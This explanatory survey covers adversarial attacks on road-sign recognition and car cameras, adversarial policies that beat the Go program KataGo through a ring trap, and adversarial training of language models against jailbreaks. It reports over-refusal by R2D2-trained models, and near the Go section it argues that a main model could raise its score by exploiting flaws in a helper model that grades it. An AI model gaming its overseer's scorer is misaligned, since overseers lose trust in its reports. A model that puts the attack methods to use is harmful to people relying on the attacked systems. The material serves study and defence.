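As a car approaches a sign, its camera sees the sign at many sizes. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this variation defeats the attack. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds objects in a whole scene, and printed them on A4 paper. They photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

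At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by a many-step attack, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would read most frames correctly and make the right decision most of the time. They wrote that adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build ones that work from most viewpoints.

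Their evidence is weaker than their paper's title suggests. The detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Greater distance also didn't always weaken the attacks. With FGSM examples made against a separate sign classifier, the recognition rate was 47% at 0.5 metres and only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% for unaltered signs. Those perturbations were coarser and showed up better from further away. A more careful reading is that each perturbation worked best at a particular distance, which is unsurprising because the attacks had optimised each picture for a single view.

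### Optimising over many views

The remedy is to put the changing view into the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance or a change of lighting, and let t(x′) be what the classifier then sees. The attacker looks for the x′ that solves

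maximise the average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards views that the network assigns to the target class. The second penalises visible change, where d measures colour difference on a scale that roughly matches human perception, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, the attacker draws a fresh sample of transformations, averages the gradient over them, and moves x′ a little. (Averaging over random draws is also how attackers got around defences that randomly resize the picture.)

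Averaging over views can alter which change an attacker picks. Suppose one change raises the target's log-probability by 3 from nearby but lowers it by 2 from further away, while another raises it by 1 from both distances. An attacker who optimises only the nearby view picks the first change. An EOT attacker picks the second, because it raises the average log-probability by 1, compared with 0.5 for the first.

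The method also works for solid objects. Here x is the colour pattern on the object's surface, and t draws the object in a random pose. For any one pose, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so

t(x) = Mx + b

with M and b recomputed for every pose. The gradient with respect to the pattern is then Mᵀ times the gradient with respect to the drawing, and the attacker can follow it as usual.

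Athalye and colleagues applied this to a model of a turtle, with "rifle" as a randomly chosen target. They included camera noise, lighting and the colour errors of 3D printing among the transformations, printed the turtle in colour, and took 100 photos of it from many viewpoints. Inception v3 classified it as a rifle in 82 photos, as another wrong class in 16, and as a turtle in 2. It classified an unaltered print correctly every time. The attack was less successful on a baseball with "espresso" as its target, which was classified as espresso 59% of the time and correctly 10% of the time.

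This answers Lu and colleagues' question, at least for a classifier whose weights the attacker knows. However, the perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views, which makes people more likely to see it.

Small changes can survive printing and photography if the attacker tunes them to particular equipment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the 2016 print test with a real printer and phone inside the attack. The attack computes the loss from the network's output on an actual photo, but computes the gradient as if printing and photography left the image unchanged, much as BPDA does for a step with no useful gradient. With L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, accuracy on the photos fell to zero in many cases. The same images worked poorly as attacks when given to the network as digital files. The experiment took 113 printouts,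 each photographed by hand, and it's hard to see how an attacker could do the same with the cameras of passing cars.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on a road sign is a set of black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed them to resemble graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. Their attack solves

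minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

The pictures xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles, and artificially cropped, brightened or distorted copies. Tᵢ moves the stickers to match the sign's position in each picture, J is the loss for the wrong answer y\*, and M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the stickers, it multiplies the distances to every printable colour, so the product is zero if the colour is printable.

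The researchers chose the mask by first running the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. This showed where the classifier was most vulnerable, and they put the stickers there.

They attacked two networks that they had built themselves. LISA-CNN is a small network with four layers, trained on 17 kinds of American sign, with an accuracy of 91%. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, has an accuracy of 95.7%. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they filmed it with a phone on a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures classified as the chosen speed limit:

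| Network | Chosen wrong answer | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the laboratory attacks succeeded by only a small margin. With the sign five feet away at a 45-degree angle, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, but a car cannot rely on manual cropping. With partly random cropping, the stickers produced the attackers' chosen answer 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and both classifiers were still wrong in at least 90% of cases. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that ordinary detectors, which locate the sign automatically, still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues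 replied that an improved version of their attack did fool YOLO.

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a nearly transparent sticker with small dots that attaches to the camera and affects every object of a given class. The attacker needs access to the victim's camera, which a person standing beside a road doesn't have.

### Tests on commercial cars

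None of these experiments used the sign recognition that manufacturers put in cars. Researchers reported the first large-scale test on such systems at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. Some published attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems. But the attacks didn't carry over well from one system to another, and overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested.

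The researchers identified one likely reason, which they call spatial memorization. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, as the car moves on. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to fool the system on every reading, because a single correct one puts the sign into memory.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the car classifies ten frames, and stickers fool it on each with a probability of 84.8%, as in the drive-by test. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. The attacker would then win at least six of the ten votes about 99% of the time. If the car remembers any correct reading, the attacker has to win all ten, and the chance is 0.848¹⁰, or about 19%. (Neighbouring frames look alike, so they don't fail independently, and the true figure would probably be higher.)

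Memory should instead help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign fooled the system on only 15% of frames, and the system stored a sign after a single reading, it would store the fake one within ten frames about 80% of the time. A careful designer would require several consistent readings before storing a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies this kind of attack, using patterns that sign recognition systems mistake for real signs.

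The strongest recent road test targeted stereo cameras rather than signs. These cameras estimate distance by matching points between two pictures taken side by side, and Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, misled them with simple repeating patterns. On one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of false distance readings triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework, and the attack worked in simulation at speeds of up to 40 km/h. It exploits the way the cameras sample and calibrate their pictures, so it needed neither gradients nor any other adversarial machine learning, although neural networks that estimate depth have a similar weakness.

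### Does the attacker need a small change?

A vandal can keep a self-driving car from detecting a stop sign by knocking the sign over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. A vandal can also make the car detect the wrong sign by covering the original with a picture of another. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. Carlini and colleagues add that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

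The stop sign is one example in a broader argument. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that give the attacker a random picture and a small norm budget, often with security as the motive. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work under such a limit, and sorted the candidates by what the attacker must preserve:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the match watchable, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping.
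- A banned visitor who wants to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard has to look like a real person, but not like any particular person.
- A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement.
- A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show it anything at all.

They found no convincing case in which the change had to be imperceptible. A subtler change often helps because the attacker can deny it or use it for longer, but attackers who can't manage one will make an obvious change. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (August 2026) reported an attempt to confuse Flock surveillance cameras with a pattern visible to any passer-by.

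A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most pictures it is a large change in every common norm. Robustness within the budget may also be a poor guide to robustness outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ budget. They changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random straight line across the picture also fooled the network, with a median of six tries and no access to the weights.

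Their other complaint concerns ordinary mistakes. An attacker can simply submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share a of inputs is under attack and all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better overall when

a > loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + gain in robust accuracy)

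PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks by 7.9 points and raised their accuracy under attack by 42.3 points. It therefore reduces total errors only if more than 7.9/50.2, or about 16%, of all inputs are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which the threshold for another defence is 7.1%. A camera that reads thousands of unaltered signs for every altered one is far below both thresholds, so these trade-offs would be worthwhile only if an error under attack did much more harm than an ordinary one.

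Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model has than on how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. FGSM examples make up a tiny fraction of possible images, but anyone with the gradient can produce one. He also defended small-norm work as basic research that may help security later. According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would generalise. By 2018 the best solutions involved training directly on the chosen norm and didn't seem to generalise to other kinds of attack.

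The main reply comes from Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who argue that a small norm budget is a minimum test. Croce and colleagues likewise call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. They also mention work on budgets closer to human perception, such as limits on rotation or colour change.

This reply is convincing when the attacker uploads an image file, because they can make every small change and many larger ones. It's less convincing for road signs, because someone with stickers can make much bigger changes but can't set a pixel to an exact value, which puts some attacks within the norm budget out of reach. In the 2016 print test, for example, the attack that left the classifier only 1.0% accurate on files left it 60.0% accurate on photographs. A sign recogniser could therefore fail the minimum test and still be fairly hard to fool from the roadside. That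 isn't safe to rely on, because the turtle and the stickers exposed coarser weaknesses in ordinary classifiers. A low score under a norm budget is still a warning about a car, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could attack it on the road.

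## A Go program beaten by a trained opponent

An opponent in a board game can influence a program only by choosing its own legal moves. It can't alter the program's input the way stickers on a road sign alter what a car's camera sees, because the program receives the exact position on the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that choosing moves is enough to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games.

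In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

### Self-play as training against an adversary

KataGo learned through self-play, in which a program plays both sides of each game. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimated chance of winning. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search preferred and its estimates match who won. The improved network plays the next games. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined.

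Self-play falls under Goodfellow's broad definition of adversarial training because the program always faces an opponent as strong as itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which gives some reason to expect a program trained this way to be robust.

In practice, though, self-play can miss weaknesses. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors has tried only rock and scissors. Playing against itself will teach it to play rock every time, and it will never discover that paper beats rock unless it happens to try paper. Some researchers had argued that such loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger.

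### The threat model

The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights or compute gradients through it. KataGo's weights stay fixed. The attacker may play any legal move, so there is no perturbation and no budget ε.

Wang and colleagues kept track of how much computation the attacker used, because they didn't want to count training a stronger program for longer as an attack. They were looking for an attacker that beats KataGo but loses to ordinary players whom KataGo would easily beat. A strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly is called an adversarial policy. Gleave and colleagues had found such policies in 2020 against simulated humanoid robots, but the robots performed below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

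### Training against a frozen copy

The training procedure resembles self-play, except that only one side learns:

1. Start with a small network with random weights.
2. Play it against a frozen copy of KataGo.
3. When the attacker searches ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Train the attacker on the positions where it was the attacker's turn, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
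5. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search, and continue.

Step 3 lets the attacker find traps. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose its replies as the searcher would, so it gives a low value to a trap that any sensible player would avoid. The attacker's search rates the same trap highly if KataGo's network gives a high probability to the moves that fall into it.

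The first attacker was trained with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This weakness is fairly minor. With a hard-coded rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against KataGo with that rule in place. The new attacker took 2,223 days of computation on one V100 graphics card, which they put at 14% of KataGo's training. (A later estimate of KataGo's training cost lowers the share to about 10%.) It also worked with the rule switched off:

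| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker's win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo but doesn't solve the problem. The attacker used just 600 visits per move and lost to human amateurs.

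### A ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and it often falls sharply only one move before the capture. A person would save the ring by first capturing the small group inside it, which is easy.

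David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers an explanation in the discussion below *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network may learn to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a line of stones has three liberties near one end and two near the other, the totals add up to five. If the ends join to form a ring, the network can count the same liberties again as a total travels round it, so the group looks safer than it is.

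Wu found that editing the position to break the ring removes KataGo's misjudgement, even if the inner group remains surrounded. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play provides few examples from which the network could learn a better method. He was more than 70% confident that network design and scarce data together cause the misjudgement.

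### People can use the attack too

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched with 100,000 visits per move.

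The trained attacker transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted their moves. People adapted better and beat five Go programs with the ring attack. The weakness is therefore common to many programs trained in similar ways, and the attacker's low win rates understate how widely it is shared.

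Ke Jie, a champion who lost 0–3 to the program AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, "dumb" moves, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is weak evidence about current programs, but his description fits the ring attack, including its origin in a weak program trained to beat a strong one.

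Beating KataGo through ordinary strong play is much harder than beating it with an adversarial attack. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start in the deciding game. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes the final win to avoiding fights and steadily building territory, which is ordinary strong play rather than an adversarial attack.

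### Defence by studying the attack

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with a ring attack in progress. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for a further 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They trained new attackers for each, mostly by continuing from earlier ones:

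| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
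| | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Ring, second separate run | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares include the compute used to train the earlier attacker that each one started from. For comparison, a copy of the defender would win half its games and have a share of 100%. The shares for all but the last attacker are far lower.

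In the "gift" attack, which was new, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to take one back. Go's rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position blocks the recapture, so the attacker's dead stones come back to life and KataGo loses. More search mostly prevents this mistake but is less effective against the ring attacks.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

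The second defence was closer to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which makes new attacks as the classifier changes. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped improving, and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The defender played 18% of its games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself. (Developers retrain language models on hostile text in similar rounds.)

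Each version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on, and it generally beat the earlier attackers too. But the final attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Its ring differed from earlier ones mainly in having a small group inside, which hardly matters to a human defender.

The rounds did make KataGo harder to attack. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so nine rounds covered few of the possible variations. Methods that use less computation to find weaknesses might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, presents one called MADRID, which it describes as not requiring an attacker to be trained.

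Retraining also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play somewhat. At 4,096 visits each, the final defended version lost 66% of games to the KataGo network it had started from. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a similar trade-off was unavoidable for their made-up data, but it shouldn't be in Go, because perfect play would be both strong and impossible to exploit. A network with limited training can still lose strength while learning to resist an attack.

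### A different kind of network

If Wu's neighbour-to-neighbour account fully explained the problem, a network that can compare distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with such a network, a vision transformer, entirely through self-play. At 512 visits, the program lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. An attacker adapted to the program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

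So convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, although it may worsen it. This test is less convincing than the others about how much compute an attack needs. The transformer had only 563 GPU days of training, against more than 20,000 for KataGo, and reached roughly top-human strength only with a lot of search. Adapting the attacker took about 409 GPU days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

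Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network to 23.91% for the mixed one. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. More importantly, nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network in this test. Training KataGo on hand-picked positions had also stopped the original attacker, but new attackers then beat it.

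### What self-play leaves out

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability, since two network designs share it. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind much of this work, adds that something about Go may also contribute.

Self-play plausibly does little to correct this fault because large rings are rare in it. If KataGo misplayed every large ring, and rings appeared in 0.1% of its self-play games, fixing the fault could improve its results in at most one game in a thousand. The actual gain would be smaller, because an opponent with the same blind spot often won't punish the mistake. The fault matters much more against an attacker, who can bring about a ring in nearly every game.

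Self-play is a form of training against an adversary, but the program faces only the opponents that self-play happens to produce. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) makes a similar point, that self-play searches for the most robust strategy and not for every way to beat a given opponent. Other forms of training against adversaries may not fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues mention methods that keep a varied population of opponents, and methods that have beaten professional poker players, as possible alternatives for Go.

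### How far the result applies to other systems

Go has a clear rule for winning, so KataGo's failure is hard to dispute. With altered photographs, researchers sometimes disagree about whether the right answer has changed. The result is also stronger because the attacker could only play legal moves, while attackers in other settings usually have far more freedom.

The same clear rule makes the attack easier to train, however, because each game is scored automatically. Someone trying to make a model give subtly bad advice would need a way to judge each attempt. The attacker also had unlimited, unmonitored practice against a fixed opponent. The owner of an online service could limit queries, look for suspicious patterns or update the model. These defences are weaker if attackers can practise on a public model first, as Pelrine's wins against other programs suggest.

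Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The result is good evidence that high average skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but we can't infer from it how often other highly capable systems have a weakness this severe.

This result applies most directly where one AI system trains against another that stays fixed. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* points out that many proposals for making AI systems safe use a "helper" model to score the main model's behaviour. If the helper has a weakness, the main model can earn a higher score by exploiting it than by behaving as intended. The main model has much the same advantages as the Go attacker, since it has a clear score to raise and many attempts at raising it, and no human has to direct it to search for the weakness.

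## Adversarial training of language models

An attacker can type anything to a language model, and a person or another model must then judge whether the answer is a failure. KataGo's attacker, by contrast, could only make legal moves, and the rules of Go determined the winner. Attackers try to get a chatbot to produce content that its developer has prohibited (a jailbreak), or they hide instructions in material that the model will read (prompt injection).

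Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 0.01 but can't change a token by a small amount, only replace it with a different one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a message, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which ones are worth trying.

A norm is also a poor measure of how much an edit changes meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. With photographs, the original label is usually still correct after a small perturbation, so a computer can count the model's errors. This doesn't work for text, because even a small edit can change the correct label.

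### Blocking injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, got around these problems by having people write many of the attacks and judge all of them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied whether adversarial training could make a system reliable enough for uses in which a single failure would be catastrophic. They used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier has to block the fourth if it introduces an injury to any character.

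The attacker tries to get a sentence that describes an injury past the classifier, and can see the classifier's score. The attacker may write any text, as long as other people agree that someone gets hurt in it.

The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, of which 10% were injurious. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one the researchers trained a new classifier with the new examples added:

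1. **Writing by hand.** Contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. **Automatic paraphrases.** GPT-3, a language model, reworded the handwritten examples, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier let through. This gave 12,514, though people judged only 21% of them injurious.
3. **Rewriting with a tool.** The tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and suggested plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This gave 4,904.

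The tool is a manual version of a gradient attack in which a person makes sure the result is still a story where someone gets hurt.

To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers removed one original snippet for each adversarial one they added. They also set a very strict threshold, blocking any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This blocked around a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could try again, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

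Of 100,033 new snippets that nobody had tampered with, 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and the classifier from the first round missed three. Adversarial training therefore did no visible harm to ordinary performance, but the test can't show whether it helped, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Two misses per 100,000 snippets would mean about 2,000 in 100 million, which is a lot if each is a catastrophe.

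The time that contractors needed to find an adversarial example is more informative. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Classifier | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The attacks now took about twice as long, but they still worked. The final classifier also caught more of the examples written against earlier versions. Examples written against the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, which suggests that the classifier's remaining faults were there before the training and not caused by it.

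The remaining examples seemed milder, often implying an injury instead of describing one. This impression comes from one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier, and it partly reflects who was attacking. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics from the contractors', they found more blatant failures. The classifier may have learned to recognise the contractors' habits as much as injuries.

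Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had improved robustness to attacks like those it used but had not eliminated failures. They attributed much of the reliability to the strict threshold, which might not be practical in other tasks. They called for stronger and more varied attacks, including automated ones, although their own attempt to train a language model as the attacker had failed.

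### Perturbing word embeddings

R2D2, a method from 2024, automatically searched for harmful strings of tokens during training. It made several models harder to attack but required enormous amounts of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoided the search by attacking the embeddings, the vectors that the model converts tokens into.

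A language model first turns each token v into a list of numbers E(v), called its embedding. Nobody can type a slightly altered embedding, but a developer can add any small perturbation to it and follow the gradient, as with pixels. With the norm limit applied to each token separately, the basic problem is

minimise over θ the average of [ max loss(E(x) + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i ]

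Here x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. The actual method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses a targeted attack. The attacker looks for the δ\* that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most likely, and the developer then solves

minimise over θ the average of [ log P(ŷ | E(x) + δ\*) − log P(y | E(x) + δ\*) ]

Strictly speaking, this isn't a min-max problem, because the attacker tries to raise only the first term while the developer cares about both. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops these conversations and instead penalises the model for drifting too far from its original answers.

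The test used 40 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, and three measures of usefulness:

| Model and training | Best attack | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Conversation score, out of 10 | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 85% | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 40% | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% |
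| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 17.5% | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 100% | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 77.5% | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 97.5% | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 10% | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 60% | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

The CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini resisted every attempt by the three automated attacks in Xhonneux and colleagues' main comparison. They describe it as 100% robust, but the fourth attack in their results succeeded 17.5% of the time.

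The last column shows why a knowledge test alone is a poor measure of usefulness. R2D2 has the best MMLU score of the Zephyr models, yet it refused more than half of a set of harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data. It had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence, so it wouldn't respond to "Tell me a story" but would if asked politely. The usual MMLU test doesn't detect this problem because it leaves out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217.

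R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack, while CAT needs 20 to make one. Over the whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, 299 times as many as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. The same fine-tuning without any attack gave essentially no robustness, so the robustness came from the perturbations.

It's less clear *why* they work. For the 7-billion-parameter models, ε was at most 7.5% of the average size of an embedding, and swapping one word for an unrelated one normally moves the embedding much further. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves that training with a larger radius in embedding space gives a better guarantee against attacks on the tokens. The proof covers only linear transformers, a much simplified kind of language model, learning linear regression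 from examples in the prompt. It also connects robustness to the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang add a penalty based on these values to the training.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a second adversary to the one that perturbs each embedding. The second adversary gives more weight to the training examples on which the model does worst, with a limit on how unequal the weights can become.

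### Perturbing hidden activations

A developer can also attack further inside the model. Split the network into a first part f, which turns text into internal values called activations, and a second part g, which turns those into an answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compare two problems:

ordinary: minimise over θ the sum of max loss(g(f(x + δ)), y)

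latent: minimise over θ the sum of max loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in both. PGD solves the inner problem in each case. The attacker in the second problem is imaginary, since nobody outside the developer's computers can alter activations. The hope is that deeper layers represent more abstract ideas, so a small push there can trigger a failure that would otherwise need a rare input nobody has thought of. The price is that some perturbed activations match no possible text, so part of the training may go towards preventing failures that could never happen.

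The early results were mixed. On Redwood's injury data, perturbing the third of 24 layers beat perturbing the embeddings by only about 1% on a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and resistance to human-written attacks. In some settings, both kinds of training made a language model more likely to respond to a hidden trigger the researchers had planted.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got stronger results by giving the attacker a particular harmful answer ỹ to aim for. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes this as a true min-max problem:

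min over θ, max over δ of [ loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) − loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

If the model gives the refusal a probability of 80% and the harmful answer 10%, the bracketed term is 0.22 − 2.30 = −2.08. A perturbation that changes these probabilities to 20% and 60% raises the term to 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. Training changes the weights so that the same perturbation no longer has this effect.

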